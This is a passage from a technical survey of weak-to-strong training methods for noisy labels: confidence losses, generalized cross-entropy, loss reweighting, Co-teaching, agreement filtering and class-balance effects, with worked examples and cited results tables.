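| 0.9 | −0.30 | +0.02 |

The two pushes are equal at 0.5 because a soft label of at least 0.5 contains a weighted hard label:

p − s = (2s − 1)(p − 1) + 2(1 − s)(p − 0.5)

The first term is the gradient of a hard "yes" with weight 2s − 1, and the second pulls the student's prediction toward 0.5. If the supervisor is calibrated, 2s − 1 equals 1 − 2e, the ideal weight for the mean classifier. A calibrated soft label therefore gives a doubtful answer the right weight for that classifier, but it also trains the student to make less confident predictions.

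Burns and colleagues used soft weak labels on their language tasks, so even naive training discounted doubtful labels. This may be one reason why dropping labels helped so little there. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. But the pattern was the same on chess, where each label was a single move with no probability attached, so soft labels can't be the whole explanation.

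If errors on yes-or-no questions are random, a pool of labels with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of its size in clean labels. At 80% accuracy that is 36%, so keeping only 20% of the pool is worse than using all of it, even if every kept label is correct. At 70% accuracy, the kept fifth would have to be about 95% correct to match the full pool, and at 60%, about 72%.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

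The auxiliary confidence loss mixes the weak label with the student's own answer. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, adding the two losses is the same as training on one blended target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's hardened prediction

The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability of "yes" is above the batch median and 0 otherwise. The weight α rises steadily over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

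Suppose the weak label is 0.2, the student leans toward "yes" and α is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The weak label made "no" four times as likely as "yes", and the target reverses those odds. If the student had leaned toward "no", the target would have been 0.05. When the student leans toward "yes", changing the weak label from 0 to 1 moves the target only from 0.75 to 1, so the supervisor's confidence has little effect and the student's own lean determines whether the target agrees with the label.

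The weak labels have most of their influence early in training. If the weak label is 0.2 and the student leans toward "yes", the target passes 0.5 when α reaches 0.375, after 10% of training. If the weak label is 0, the target passes 0.5 after about 13%. For smaller students, α stops at 0.5, so a fully confident weak label can still hold the target at 0.5.

When student and supervisor disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so siding with the student helps on average only if it is more accurate than the supervisor by the end of the warm-up. The results fit this account. The loss did slightly worse than naive training for smaller students, and its large PGR gains came when the gap between the models was wide. It also helped little or did harm on datasets where larger models did worse even with gold labels.

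Burns and colleagues found that students trained this way copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the gold labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. The loss also reduced the damage from training too long. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, choosing the stopping point with gold labels instead of weak labels added 15 points of PGR under naive training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

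These gains are for the language tasks. On chess, the best method was bootstrapping, in which models of increasing size each label data for the next. On chat preferences, it was extra pretraining on the conversations without their ratings. The team used gold labels while developing its methods but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets, so tuning alone does not explain the GPT-4 result.

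They also tried a loss that does depend on how confident the student is. Its target is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. With a weak label of 0.2, a student probability of 0.9 gives a target of 0.69, and a student probability of 0.6 gives 0.27. This loss beat naive training on two language tasks but did worse than the main loss.

### Later tests of the confidence loss

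EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments on open models, and the next section takes up its results. In image classification, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced the fixed α with a weight β that differs from image to image. Their formula simplifies to

β = p(supervisor's class) / (p(supervisor's class) + p(student's top class))

where both probabilities are the student's. They describe β as a way for the student to rely on its own prediction when it is confident. The printed formula does the opposite. If the student gives 0.90 to its own choice and 0.05 to the supervisor's, β is about 0.05, so the target is almost entirely the weak label. β can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches that value only when the two models choose the same class. Swapping the two terms would give 0.95 in this example and match the description. The experiments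 may have used that version, so it is unclear which rule produced the results.

The table shows accuracy in percent for students trained only on the supervisor's outputs. Naive training here means fitting the supervisor's soft labels. The CIFAR-100 rows show the pairs with the smallest and largest gains from the adaptive loss. In the last row, the student was pretrained on the images without labels.

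| Supervisor → student | Dataset | Supervisor | Naive | Fixed α | Adaptive β | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | CIFAR-100 | 72.40 | 76.45 | 76.37 | 76.66 | 77.20 |
| MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 | 80.43 |
| ResNet50 → ViT-B | ImageNet | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 83.53 |

The adaptive loss beat the fixed one in all five CIFAR-100 pairs and on both tasks with a pretrained student, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 points. With the pretrained student, which is the closest match to weak-to-strong training, neither loss improved much on naive training. Guo and colleagues also found that the fixed loss was more sensitive to the choice of α than their adaptive loss was to its temperature. A developer without gold labels would have to guess α.

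Both losses have since served as baselines for language models too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses them with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one, and with a similar Qwen pair.

### Generalized cross-entropy

Ordinary cross-entropy pushes hardest on the labels that the student finds least plausible. With correct labels this is useful, because those are the examples the student has yet to learn. With weak labels, many of them are mistakes. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a loss that reduces this emphasis. Here p is the student's probability of the given label, whatever the number of classes, and q is a setting between 0 and 1:

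loss = (1 − p^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. Differentiating with respect to the network's parameters gives

gradient = −p^(q−1) ∇p = p^q × (−∇p / p)

The term in brackets is the gradient of cross-entropy, so the new loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q, a weight that comes from the student and changes at every update. The next table shows the size of the gradient on the logit of the given label.

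| Student's probability of the label | Weight at q = 0.7 | Push, cross-entropy | Push, q = 0.7 | Push, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

At q = 0.7, the student learns most from labels to which it assigns an intermediate probability and little from those to which it assigns a low one, even when they are correct. At q = 1, where the loss is the mean absolute error, this can slow learning severely. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, a network trained with the mean absolute error never passed 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% in seven. Zhang and Sabuncu chose 0.7 as a compromise.

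When Zhang and Sabuncu replaced 40% of the labels with random other classes, the new loss raised accuracy from 81.88% to 87.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.20% to 61.77% on CIFAR-100. They used noisy labels, not gold ones, to choose the epoch at which to measure accuracy. The loss did less well when the errors followed a pattern, such as trucks labeled as automobiles. With 40% patterned errors, it lowered accuracy from 80.11% to 76.74% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 42.74% to 47.22% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the networks became confident in wrong labels when the confused classes looked alike. When a network is confident in a wrong label, p is high and the mislabeled example gets nearly full weight.

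A truncated version sets the gradient to zero when p is 0.5 or less, so the student's own predictions determine which labels are filtered out. Because an untrained network gives almost every label a low probability, the filter starts only after 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100. It brought CIFAR-10 accuracy under the patterned errors back up to 82.28%.

Burns and colleagues tried generalized cross-entropy on weak labels, without tuning it thoroughly, and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. The result is plausible, though, because a weak supervisor's errors depend on the question and so are more like patterned errors than random ones.

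### Why weights can fade

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) presents the case against reweighting. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs and multiplied the loss on one class by weights as extreme as 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 epochs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random initialization.

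This follows from the shape of cross-entropy. Let m be the log-odds that the network gives to a training label. Once the network fits the label well, the loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight w therefore acts like a fixed shift of ln w in m. For a weight of 256 the shift is 5.5, and for a weight of 0.1 it is −2.3. A network that can fit all its training labels keeps reducing its loss by making its outputs larger, so m keeps growing while the shift stays the same. A shift of 5.5 is larger than m when m = 5, but only about 1% of m when m = 500. Only a weight of zero keeps its effect as m grows, because ln 0 is minus infinity. A student can eventually learn a wrong label that has a weight of 0.1, but it never trains on one that the developer has dropped.

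For linear models, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent settles on the same boundary for any positive weights, which affect only how fast it gets there. If no straight boundary can, the weights permanently shift the solution on the part of the data that the model can't separate. Their theory also favors larger weights for examples near the boundary, because those weights speed up training. Confidence weighting often gives such examples smaller weights, since doubtful labels tend to belong to hard questions.

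Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than weighting individual labels by reliability, so their experiments bear only indirectly on weak labels. The proof covers arbitrary positive weights, so it is reasonable to extend their findings to weights on individual labels. When they flipped 5% of the training labels, the class weights still had little effect as long as the network could fit the flipped labels. Removing examples from one class, by contrast, had a lasting effect on the predictions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and reached consistent conclusions.

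### When the weights still matter

Stopping training early preserves the effect of the weights, because the network has not yet fitted every label. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, also preserves it by keeping m from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit m, and it did not restore the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, restored some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not determine why.

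But how strongly the weights affect the model then depends on when training stops or how large the penalty is. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same point about regularization. A developer who gives a doubtful label a weight of 0.2 can't tell from that number how much the label will influence the trained model.

Byrd and Lipton also finetuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, its share of "yes" answers took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually finetune BERT for three or four. Burns and colleagues also trained briefly in their weak-to-strong experiments, for one epoch on chat preferences, two on the language tasks and five on chess, so confidence weights would probably still have had an effect in those runs. A large student with only a few hundred labels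 could fit them much sooner, and the effect of the weights would then fade earlier.

The effect of soft labels, by contrast, persists. A student that fits a soft label of 0.6 perfectly ends with log-odds of 0.41, so the finished model keeps the supervisor's uncertainty and mistakes.

To check for fading without gold labels, a developer can train one student with the weights and two without, each from a different random seed. If the weighted student's answers differ from an unweighted student's no more than the two unweighted students' answers differ from each other, the weights have had no detectable effect on the answers.

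## Selecting labels by the student's own loss

Training computes the student's loss on every weak label, and that loss can serve as a confidence score. A low loss means that the student already gives the label a high probability. Small-loss selection keeps the labels with the lowest loss and drops the rest. Because the score comes from the student, the supervisor only has to supply answers.

The method comes from research on image classifiers trained from scratch. When some labels are wrong at random, a network fits the correct ones first, because they follow patterns that many images share. It has to memorize each wrong label separately, which takes longer. During the first epochs, wrong labels therefore tend to have higher losses than correct ones. Later the network memorizes the wrong labels, and the difference disappears.

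### Co-teaching

A network that selects its own examples is prone to confirmation bias, because training on a wrong label lowers its loss and makes the network likely to select it again. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, reduce this risk by training two networks that start from different random weights. For each batch:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example.
2. Each network selects the share R of the batch on which its loss is lowest.
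3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected.

The share falls during training:

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

T is the number of epochs and τ is the assumed share of wrong labels. With batches of 128 and τ = 0.45, each network passes on about 99 examples after five epochs and 70 from the tenth epoch onward. Early on, the networks can train on nearly all examples because they have not yet begun to memorize wrong labels, but the share has to fall before memorization begins.

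The exchange helps because networks with different starting weights make different selection mistakes. If one network selects a mislabeled image, the other network trains on it, so the mistake doesn't feed directly back into the first.

### Results under artificial noise

Han and colleagues corrupted the labels of clean image datasets in two ways. Random noise changes a label to any other class with equal probability. Pair noise changes labels from a given class to one fixed other class, to imitate labelers who confuse similar things. The table shows accuracy in percent over the last ten of 200 epochs. The single-network column shows a version of MentorNet that trains one network on its own small-loss examples. Loss correction instead estimates how often each class is mislabeled as each other class and adjusts the predictions to match.

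| Dataset and noise | No selection | Single network | Co-teaching | Loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 20% | 76.25 | 80.76 | 82.32 | 84.55 |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 48.87 | 71.10 | 74.02 | 59.83 |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.50 | 58.14 | 72.62 | 6.61 |
| CIFAR-100, random 20% | 47.55 | 52.13 | 54.23 | 61.87 |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | 25.21 | 39.00 | 41.37 | 41.04 |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 31.99 | 31.60 | 34.81 | 1.60 |

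Under random noise, most of the gain came from selecting small-loss examples, and the second network added only 2 to 3 points. Exchanging the selected examples between networks helped most on CIFAR-10 with pair noise, where it added 14.5 points. On CIFAR-100, every method did poorly with pair noise, and Co-teaching beat training without selection by less than 3 points.

Han and colleagues set τ to the true noise rate, which they knew because they had added the noise themselves. On MNIST, they also tested what happens when τ is wrong:

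| Noise | Half the true rate | Three quarters | True rate | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 45% | 66.74 | 77.86 | 87.63 | 97.89 | 69.47 |
| Random 50% | 75.89 | 82.00 | 91.32 | 98.62 | 79.43 |
| Random 20% | 94.94 | 96.25 | 97.25 | 98.90 | 99.39 |

Setting τ to the true noise rate never gave the best result. If a network keeps exactly as many labels as are correct, every wrong label it keeps takes the place of a correct one, so dropping somewhat more should give a cleaner set. But with heavy noise, dropping too many scored 19 to 28 points below the best setting. A developer who knew the noise rate exactly would still need gold labels to find the best value of τ.

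The timing of this decrease can also cause problems. On MNIST, it made little difference whether the share stopped falling after 5, 10 or 15 epochs, apart from one poor combination. But Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that the right stopping point varied with the amount of noise, so they instead trained two networks separately to convergence, using dropout to limit memorization, and then applied Co-teaching.

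### Selecting among disagreements

The exchange works only while the two networks differ. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, measured the distance between the networks' output probabilities on MNIST and found that it shrank as Co-teaching went on, until the method was close to a single network selecting its own training examples.

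Their version, Co-teaching+, adds a step in which the networks set aside every example in a batch on which they predict the same class. Each network then picks its small-loss examples from the rest and passes them to the other. In the MNIST measurements, training the networks only on examples they disagreed on kept them from becoming alike.

Disagreement between the networks does not show which labels are correct, so the loss is still needed to select them. An older method, Decoupling, trains on every example where its networks disagree, regardless of loss, and Han and colleagues found that the labels it selected on MNIST were no cleaner than the full set.

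On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Co-teaching+ raised accuracy over Co-teaching from 37.09% to 41.19% with 50% random noise and from 45.60% to 47.73% with 20%. With 45% pair noise, Co-teaching+ did slightly worse than Co-teaching, at 26.54% against 27.41%. Both were close to the 26.14% of a network trained on every label. In the Co-teaching+ runs, the two networks trained with plain Co-teaching for the first 100 epochs.

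Yu and colleagues also offer a schedule for developers who have only a rough estimate of the noise rate. After the tenth epoch, the share of each batch that the networks keep continues to fall slowly until the drop rate is twice the estimate. With an estimate of 30% and 200 epochs, the networks keep 70% at epoch 10, 55% at epoch 105 and 40% at the end. This fits the MNIST results, in which dropping more than the noise rate usually helped.

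### What changes with a pretrained student

A developer with weak labels does not know the noise rate. The supervisor's accuracy on held-out gold labels gives an estimate, but only for questions like the ones that have gold labels, and the supervisor is probably wrong more often on harder questions. Liu and Alahi (2024) found in *Co-Supervised Learning* that existing methods for estimating the rate without gold labels gave values far from the observed rates in weak-to-strong training. They attribute this to the methods' assumption that models or examples are independent.

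Students also may not learn wrong labels later than correct ones. Burns and colleagues saw student accuracy rise and then fall, which suggests that students do pick up some of the supervisor's errors after learning the task. But a supervisor's errors often follow patterns, which a student can learn from many examples without memorizing any of them. Wrong labels that fit a learned pattern have a low loss, so small-loss selection keeps them.

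Co-teaching takes ten epochs to reach its final share of kept examples, whereas weak-to-strong training often lasts only one or two. In a single epoch the student sees each label once, so its loss on that label reflects only pretraining and earlier labels, not memorization of the label itself. This makes the loss a cleaner score than in the image experiments, except at the start, when the student has not yet learned what the task is.

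Finally, two copies of one pretrained model may make the same mistakes. Both papers started their networks from different random weights, whereas two copies of a strong student might differ only in a new output layer and the order of the data. From the start, Co-teaching would resemble training a single network, and Co-teaching+ would have few disagreements to train on. Two students from different model families should differ more. Either way, the developer has to train two large models instead of one.

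### Which labels the rule removes

A more basic difficulty is that the student's loss on a weak label measures its disagreement with the supervisor, and the supervisor may be right. Take yes-or-no questions with hard labels. The loss is above ln 2, or 0.69, exactly when the student prefers the other answer. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time and the student, partway through training, 70% of the time, with independent errors. The two then disagree on 38% of the questions:

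- on 24%, the supervisor is right and the student is wrong
- on 14%, the student is right and the supervisor is wrong

Dropping all the disputed labels raises purity from 80% to 90%. But 63% of the dropped labels were correct, and only those correct labels could have corrected the student. Each remaining label matches the student's own answer, so training on it can make the student more confident but cannot directly change its answer to that question.

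As the student improves, the supervisor is right in fewer of their disagreements, and in only 31% of them if the student reaches 90% accuracy. As with the auxiliary confidence loss, favoring the student's predictions over the supervisor's labels helps only once the student is more accurate than the supervisor. Dropping only the labels with the highest loss is safer than dropping every label the student disagrees with, because it removes only the most confident disagreements. This helps as long as the student's confidence tracks its accuracy.

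With soft labels, ranking by the student's loss is partly a filter on the supervisor's confidence. Cross-entropy against a soft label of 0.6 is at least 0.67, even when the student also predicts 0.6. A student that predicts 0.6 for a label of 0.99 has a loss of only 0.51. The rule would therefore drop the label that the student matches exactly before the one that it is far from matching. Subtracting the label's own entropy from the loss removes this effect.

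### EleutherAI's tests

EleutherAI tested several ways of using the student's own judgment in weak-to-strong training. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model supervised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25 yes-or-no language datasets, mostly those of Burns and colleagues. The team excluded four datasets on which every model was nearly perfect, leaving 21. They measured AUC instead of accuracy, trained for up to three epochs, and stopped each run at the point where the student best predicted held-out weak labels. On all 21 datasets, the students recovered part of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels.

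The filtering test used probes, which are small classifiers trained on another model's internal activations. EleutherAI trained them to predict the weak labels from the middle layer of the pretrained Llama model. One probe was a logistic regression, and another averaged the labels of an example's 50 nearest neighbors. Both were too simple to memorize individual labels, so a label that differed strongly from a probe's prediction did not fit the pattern in the student's representations. EleutherAI dropped the 10% of labels that differed most from the probe's predictions and trained the student on the rest. A third filter, TopoFilter, is an existing method that also uses nearest neighbors. On seven datasets, its first step alone removed more than 10% of the labels.

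All three filters did worse than training on every label, although probe-based methods occasionally won on single datasets. EleutherAI gives the results only as charts. Dropping a tenth of the labels could not have helped much. If a pool is 80% correct and the dropped tenth is right half the time, the formula for random errors makes the full pool equivalent to 36% as many clean labels, and dropping the tenth raises that figure only to 40%. By the same formula, removing labels that are right more than about two thirds of the time does harm. The baseline may also have left less room for improvement, because EleutherAI's default loss included the auxiliary confidence loss, which already discounts labels that conflict with the student's predictions.

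The nearest-neighbor probe resembles the cut statistic, which usually improved students. But the cut-statistic experiments used gold labels to set the coverage, and their weak labels came from simple rules instead of a finetuned model. Either difference could explain why a similar idea failed here.

In another test, unlike in small-loss selection, the student trained only on examples where its own prediction was close to 50%, with the median confidence of the weak labels as the cutoff. This drops both the labels the student confidently agrees with and those it confidently rejects. It was not convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy. Two rounds of relabeling the whole training set with the trained student and then training a fresh copy did not bring consistent gains either.

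The confidence loss came closest to helping. It beat cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a one-sided t-test on the size of the differences gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses their ranks, gave p = .079. The win count alone looks like stronger evidence, since 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time if the two losses were equally likely to win on each dataset. The confidence loss therefore probably helped more often than not, but some of the five datasets where it did worse must have been among those with the larger differences. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues also found little effect at these model sizes and that larger students might respond differently.

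### Consistency with several supervisors

Liu and Alahi use a preset limit on disagreement, so they do not need the noise rate. They replace the single supervisor with several specialists, each trained on part of the task, and assign each image to the specialist whose answer is closest to the current student's. They then train a separate student under each specialist and keep an image's label only if that student's prediction is consistent with both the specialist's label and the general student's prediction.

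Here, a label counts as consistent if it is among the student's top three classes. The filter can keep a label that the student ranks second, and that label can then correct the student. With 1,000 classes, this rule removes only labels to which the student assigns quite low probability. It has no equivalent on yes-or-no questions, where a top-two rule would keep every label and a top-one rule would keep only labels that match the student's prediction.

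In the main experiment, up to eight versions of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised the much stronger DINOv2 on ImageNet. The full method beat a single supervisor by more than 15% in PGR. Part of this gain came from the specialists' better labels, but the filter improved results in every setting Liu and Alahi tested. The filter itself uses no gold labels. They trained only a linear layer on top of each image model, and they say it is unclear whether the findings apply to language.

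### Answers on which both models agree

Agreement is much stronger evidence that a label is correct on open-ended questions, because two models rarely reach the same wrong number. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* applies this to math problems. The student, Llama2-70B, solves each problem after seeing four of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt, and the problem stays in the training set if their final answers match. The table shows results on GSM8K in percent. The last column shows a student trained only on supervisor solutions with correct answers, which a developer could not identify without gold labels.

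| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Purity after filtering | Student, all weak labels | Student, agreed answers | Student, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 25.17 | 87.97 | 29.04 | 42.91 | 46.40 |
| Llama2-7B | 33.81 | 89.82 | 42.38 | 53.68 | 54.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.51 | 92.38 | 61.33 | 65.96 | 67.55 |

The agreement rule achieved between 74% and 96% of the gain from perfect filtering. However, the student needed little from the supervisor. It scored 56.48% with four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt and no finetuning, compared with 42.91% after training on Gemma's agreed solutions. It reached 59.21% after training on its own solutions to the same questions, and 58.61% after training on all its own solutions without a filter. With Gemma as supervisor, the filter therefore added only 0.6 points.

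On the harder MATH problems, the two models seldom agreed, so the filter kept only 448 of 6,000 questions with Gemma as supervisor and 584 with Mistral. The student trained on Mistral's agreed solutions scored 12.4%, below the 14.4% it reached with all of Mistral's solutions. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* then added random unmatched questions to enlarge the training sets, which loses much of the purity gained by filtering.

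The paper also uses the disagreements for training. The improved student solves each problem ten times, and if at least six answers match, the method treats that answer as correct. It then builds a preference pair, with one of the student's matching solutions as the preferred response and a supervisor's solution that has a different answer as the rejected one. Training on these pairs raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.6 to 8.5 points. On MATH, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points with one training method and rose by 1.0 to 2.2 with another. The student's majority answer is less often right on MATH, so more of the pairs teach the wrong preference.

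In a test closer to realistic use, Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on olympiad problems. The filter kept 746 of 6,020 questions, and the student trained on them beat the naively trained student by 0.32 percentage points, or one question out of 313. Preference training then widened the lead to ten questions.

None of these steps uses gold labels, but the team used them to decide how many times to repeat the steps. It ran two rounds of filtering on GSM8K and only one on MATH because so many of the MATH training labels were wrong, which it could know only from the gold answers.

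### Estimating what the student knows

The student's loss shows that the student disagrees with the supervisor, but not which of them is right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question. Lang and colleagues trained the classifier on gold labels from ARC, a set of science questions, and let the student use its own answer whenever the classifier gave that answer at least an 80% chance of being right.

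The advantage over the confidence losses was clearest when the supervisor was weak. GPT-2 scored 64.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it supervised scored 65.9% after naive training and 62.2% with the auxiliary confidence loss, which in this case reinforced its mistakes. The Qwen model scored 68.6% with the classifier, still far below the ceiling of 89.9%.

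With a stronger supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters, removing only the classifier lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on SciQ, 1.1 on BoolQ and 2.5 on CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading. Removing only the blending of weak labels with those of similar questions lowered accuracy less, by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

The classifier is only useful if it works on questions without gold labels. Trained on ARC, it had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.79 on both BoolQ and CosmosQA. The AUC fell to 0.64 on Winogrande, a harder commonsense test, and to 0.48 on GSM8K, slightly worse than chance. Training on GSM8K itself raised the GSM8K AUC only to 0.69. Using the classifier to decide which of the student's mathematics answers to trust would therefore require gold labels from mathematics, and the classifier would still often be wrong.

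## How filtering distorts the balance of classes

Confidence scores usually run higher for some answers than for others, so a single threshold keeps a larger share of some classes than of others. The student then trains on a different mix of answers from the one the supervisor produced. If class k has share p_k of the weak labels and coverage c_k, its share after filtering is

new share of k = p_k c_k / Σ p_j c_j

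where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose 80% of the labels are "no" and 20% are "yes", and a threshold keeps 70% of the "no" labels and 30% of the "yes" labels. The kept labels are 56% and 6% of the pool, so the mix changes from 80/20 to about 90/10.

The odds of "no" against "yes" rise from 4:1 to 9.3:1. If the filter keeps a random sample within each class, a student trained with cross-entropy shifts its log-odds toward "no" by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, on every question. The student then gives a 39% chance of "yes" to a question that should get 60%, and it answers "yes" only when the chance should be above 70%.

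Overall accuracy can hide this damage, because a student that always answered "no" would still score 80%. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

### Where the imbalance comes from

The supervisor may be worse at recognizing a rare class. In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) trained FixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. On a balanced test set, the network recognized 98.5% and 99.7% of the images in the two largest classes but only 8.4% of those in the smallest. Its predictions of the smallest class were right 97.7% of the time, so it must have predicted that class only about 9 times for every 100 images that belonged to it. The class was therefore badly underrepresented in the network's predictions before any filtering.

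The 97.7% probably overstates the purity of these labels in the training pool, where other classes are far larger. If all the errors came from a class 50 times as common, fewer than half of the labels for the smallest class would be correct.

A supervisor may also choose one class too often. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) measured this in labels that a large language model gave to datasets with balanced classes. The labels stayed close to balanced on film reviews and news topics, but on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions, the most frequent label appeared about twice as often as the least frequent.

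A confidence threshold can magnify such a skew. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and the supervisor doubles the odds of "yes" on each one. It labels two thirds of the questions "yes", though the correct share is half. A threshold of 0.9 keeps 18.2% of the pool as "yes" and 5.3% as "no", which raises the share of "yes" labels to 78%. Of the kept labels, 91% of the "yes" labels are correct, compared with 97% of the "no" labels.

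Finally, the same score can correspond to different accuracy in different classes. Suppose labels scored 0.9 are correct 95% of the time for "no" and 85% for "yes", and the two answers are equally common at that score. The scores are calibrated overall, but the threshold is too strict for "no" and too lenient for "yes". Low coverage in a class could therefore mean that the supervisor is inaccurate on that class or that the supervisor gives correct labels low scores, and telling these apart requires gold labels from that class.

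The remedies change different parts of the process and depend on different information.

| Remedy | What it changes | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentile in every class | Which labels stay | The supervisor's own mix of answers |
| Quota for each class | Which labels stay | The assumed true mix |
| Distribution alignment | The labeler's probabilities | The assumed true mix |
| Class-rebalancing self-training | How many labels each class adds | The relative class sizes, and the labels for rare classes |
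| Logit adjustment | The student's outputs or loss | The mix the student learned from, and its calibration |
| Batch median | The student's own yes-or-no targets | An even split in every batch |

### Percentiles and quotas

Keeping the same percentage of labels in every class makes all the c_k equal, so the formula returns the original shares. This rule needs only a good ranking within each class, but it preserves any skew in the supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues used it in their filtering test, so a distorted class mix cannot explain why filtering stopped helping at higher label accuracy. The problem was also hidden in their data, because they dropped examples from any class that made up more than 55% of a dataset and tested on balanced sets.

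A quota sets the number of labels instead. *Dual-Domain Fusion for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025), a method for classifying signals, applies a confidence threshold and then requires the same number of labels in each class:

labels kept in class n = (1/N) Σ (labels in each class)

where N is the number of classes. A class with too few confident labels can fill its quota only if the developer lowers its threshold or repeats its examples. Lower thresholds for rare classes are the approach of FreeMatch, and *DialogGraph-LLM* (2025) applies the same kind of rule to a language model that identifies speakers' intentions.

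*SemiScope* (2026), which classifies security data, warns about oversampling a rare class with SMOTE, a technique that creates new examples near existing ones. If some of the existing examples have wrong labels, SMOTE creates more examples in the wrong region.

An equal quota for each class can lower purity when the classes are not equally common. Suppose a pool has 8,000 questions whose answer is "no" and 2,000 whose answer is "yes", and the supervisor is right on 90% of each. It produces 7,400 "no" labels, of which 7,200 are correct, and 2,600 "yes" labels, of which 1,800 are correct. A developer who wrongly assumes an even split keeps 2,500 labels of each class. Since only 1,800 "yes" labels are correct, at least 700 of the kept "yes" labels are wrong. Even if the confidence score ranked every label perfectly, purity could not exceed 86%, which is below the 90% of the unfiltered pool.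 With quotas of 4,000 "no" and 1,000 "yes" labels, the same perfect ranking would keep only correct labels.

The student also learns the wrong class balance from the wrong quota. The ratio of "no" to "yes" in its training labels is 1:1 instead of 4:1, which raises its log-odds of "yes" by ln 4, or about 1.39. Ignoring the effect of wrong labels, it would answer "yes" whenever the true chance of "yes" was above 20%, rather than 50%. In general, the shift equals the log-odds of "yes" in the assumed mix minus the log-odds of "yes" in the true mix.

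### Distribution alignment

Distribution alignment corrects the labeler's probabilities before it chooses a label. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, multiply each prediction q by a ratio for each class and rescale the results to add up to 1:

aligned q = normalize(q × p(y) / p̃(y))

p(y) is the distribution of classes in the gold labels, and p̃(y) is the model's average prediction on unlabeled data over the last 128 batches. An older method pushed the model to predict every class equally often, which is wrong when some classes are more common than others.

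Alignment moves the average prediction toward the true mix of classes, but a confidence threshold applied afterwards can still distort the mix of kept labels. Suppose the true mix is 80% "no", and the labeler gives "no" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.81 on two questions, an average of 0.90. Alignment changes them to 0.98 and 0.65, an average of 0.82. A threshold of 0.9 then keeps only the first label, so every kept label is a "no".

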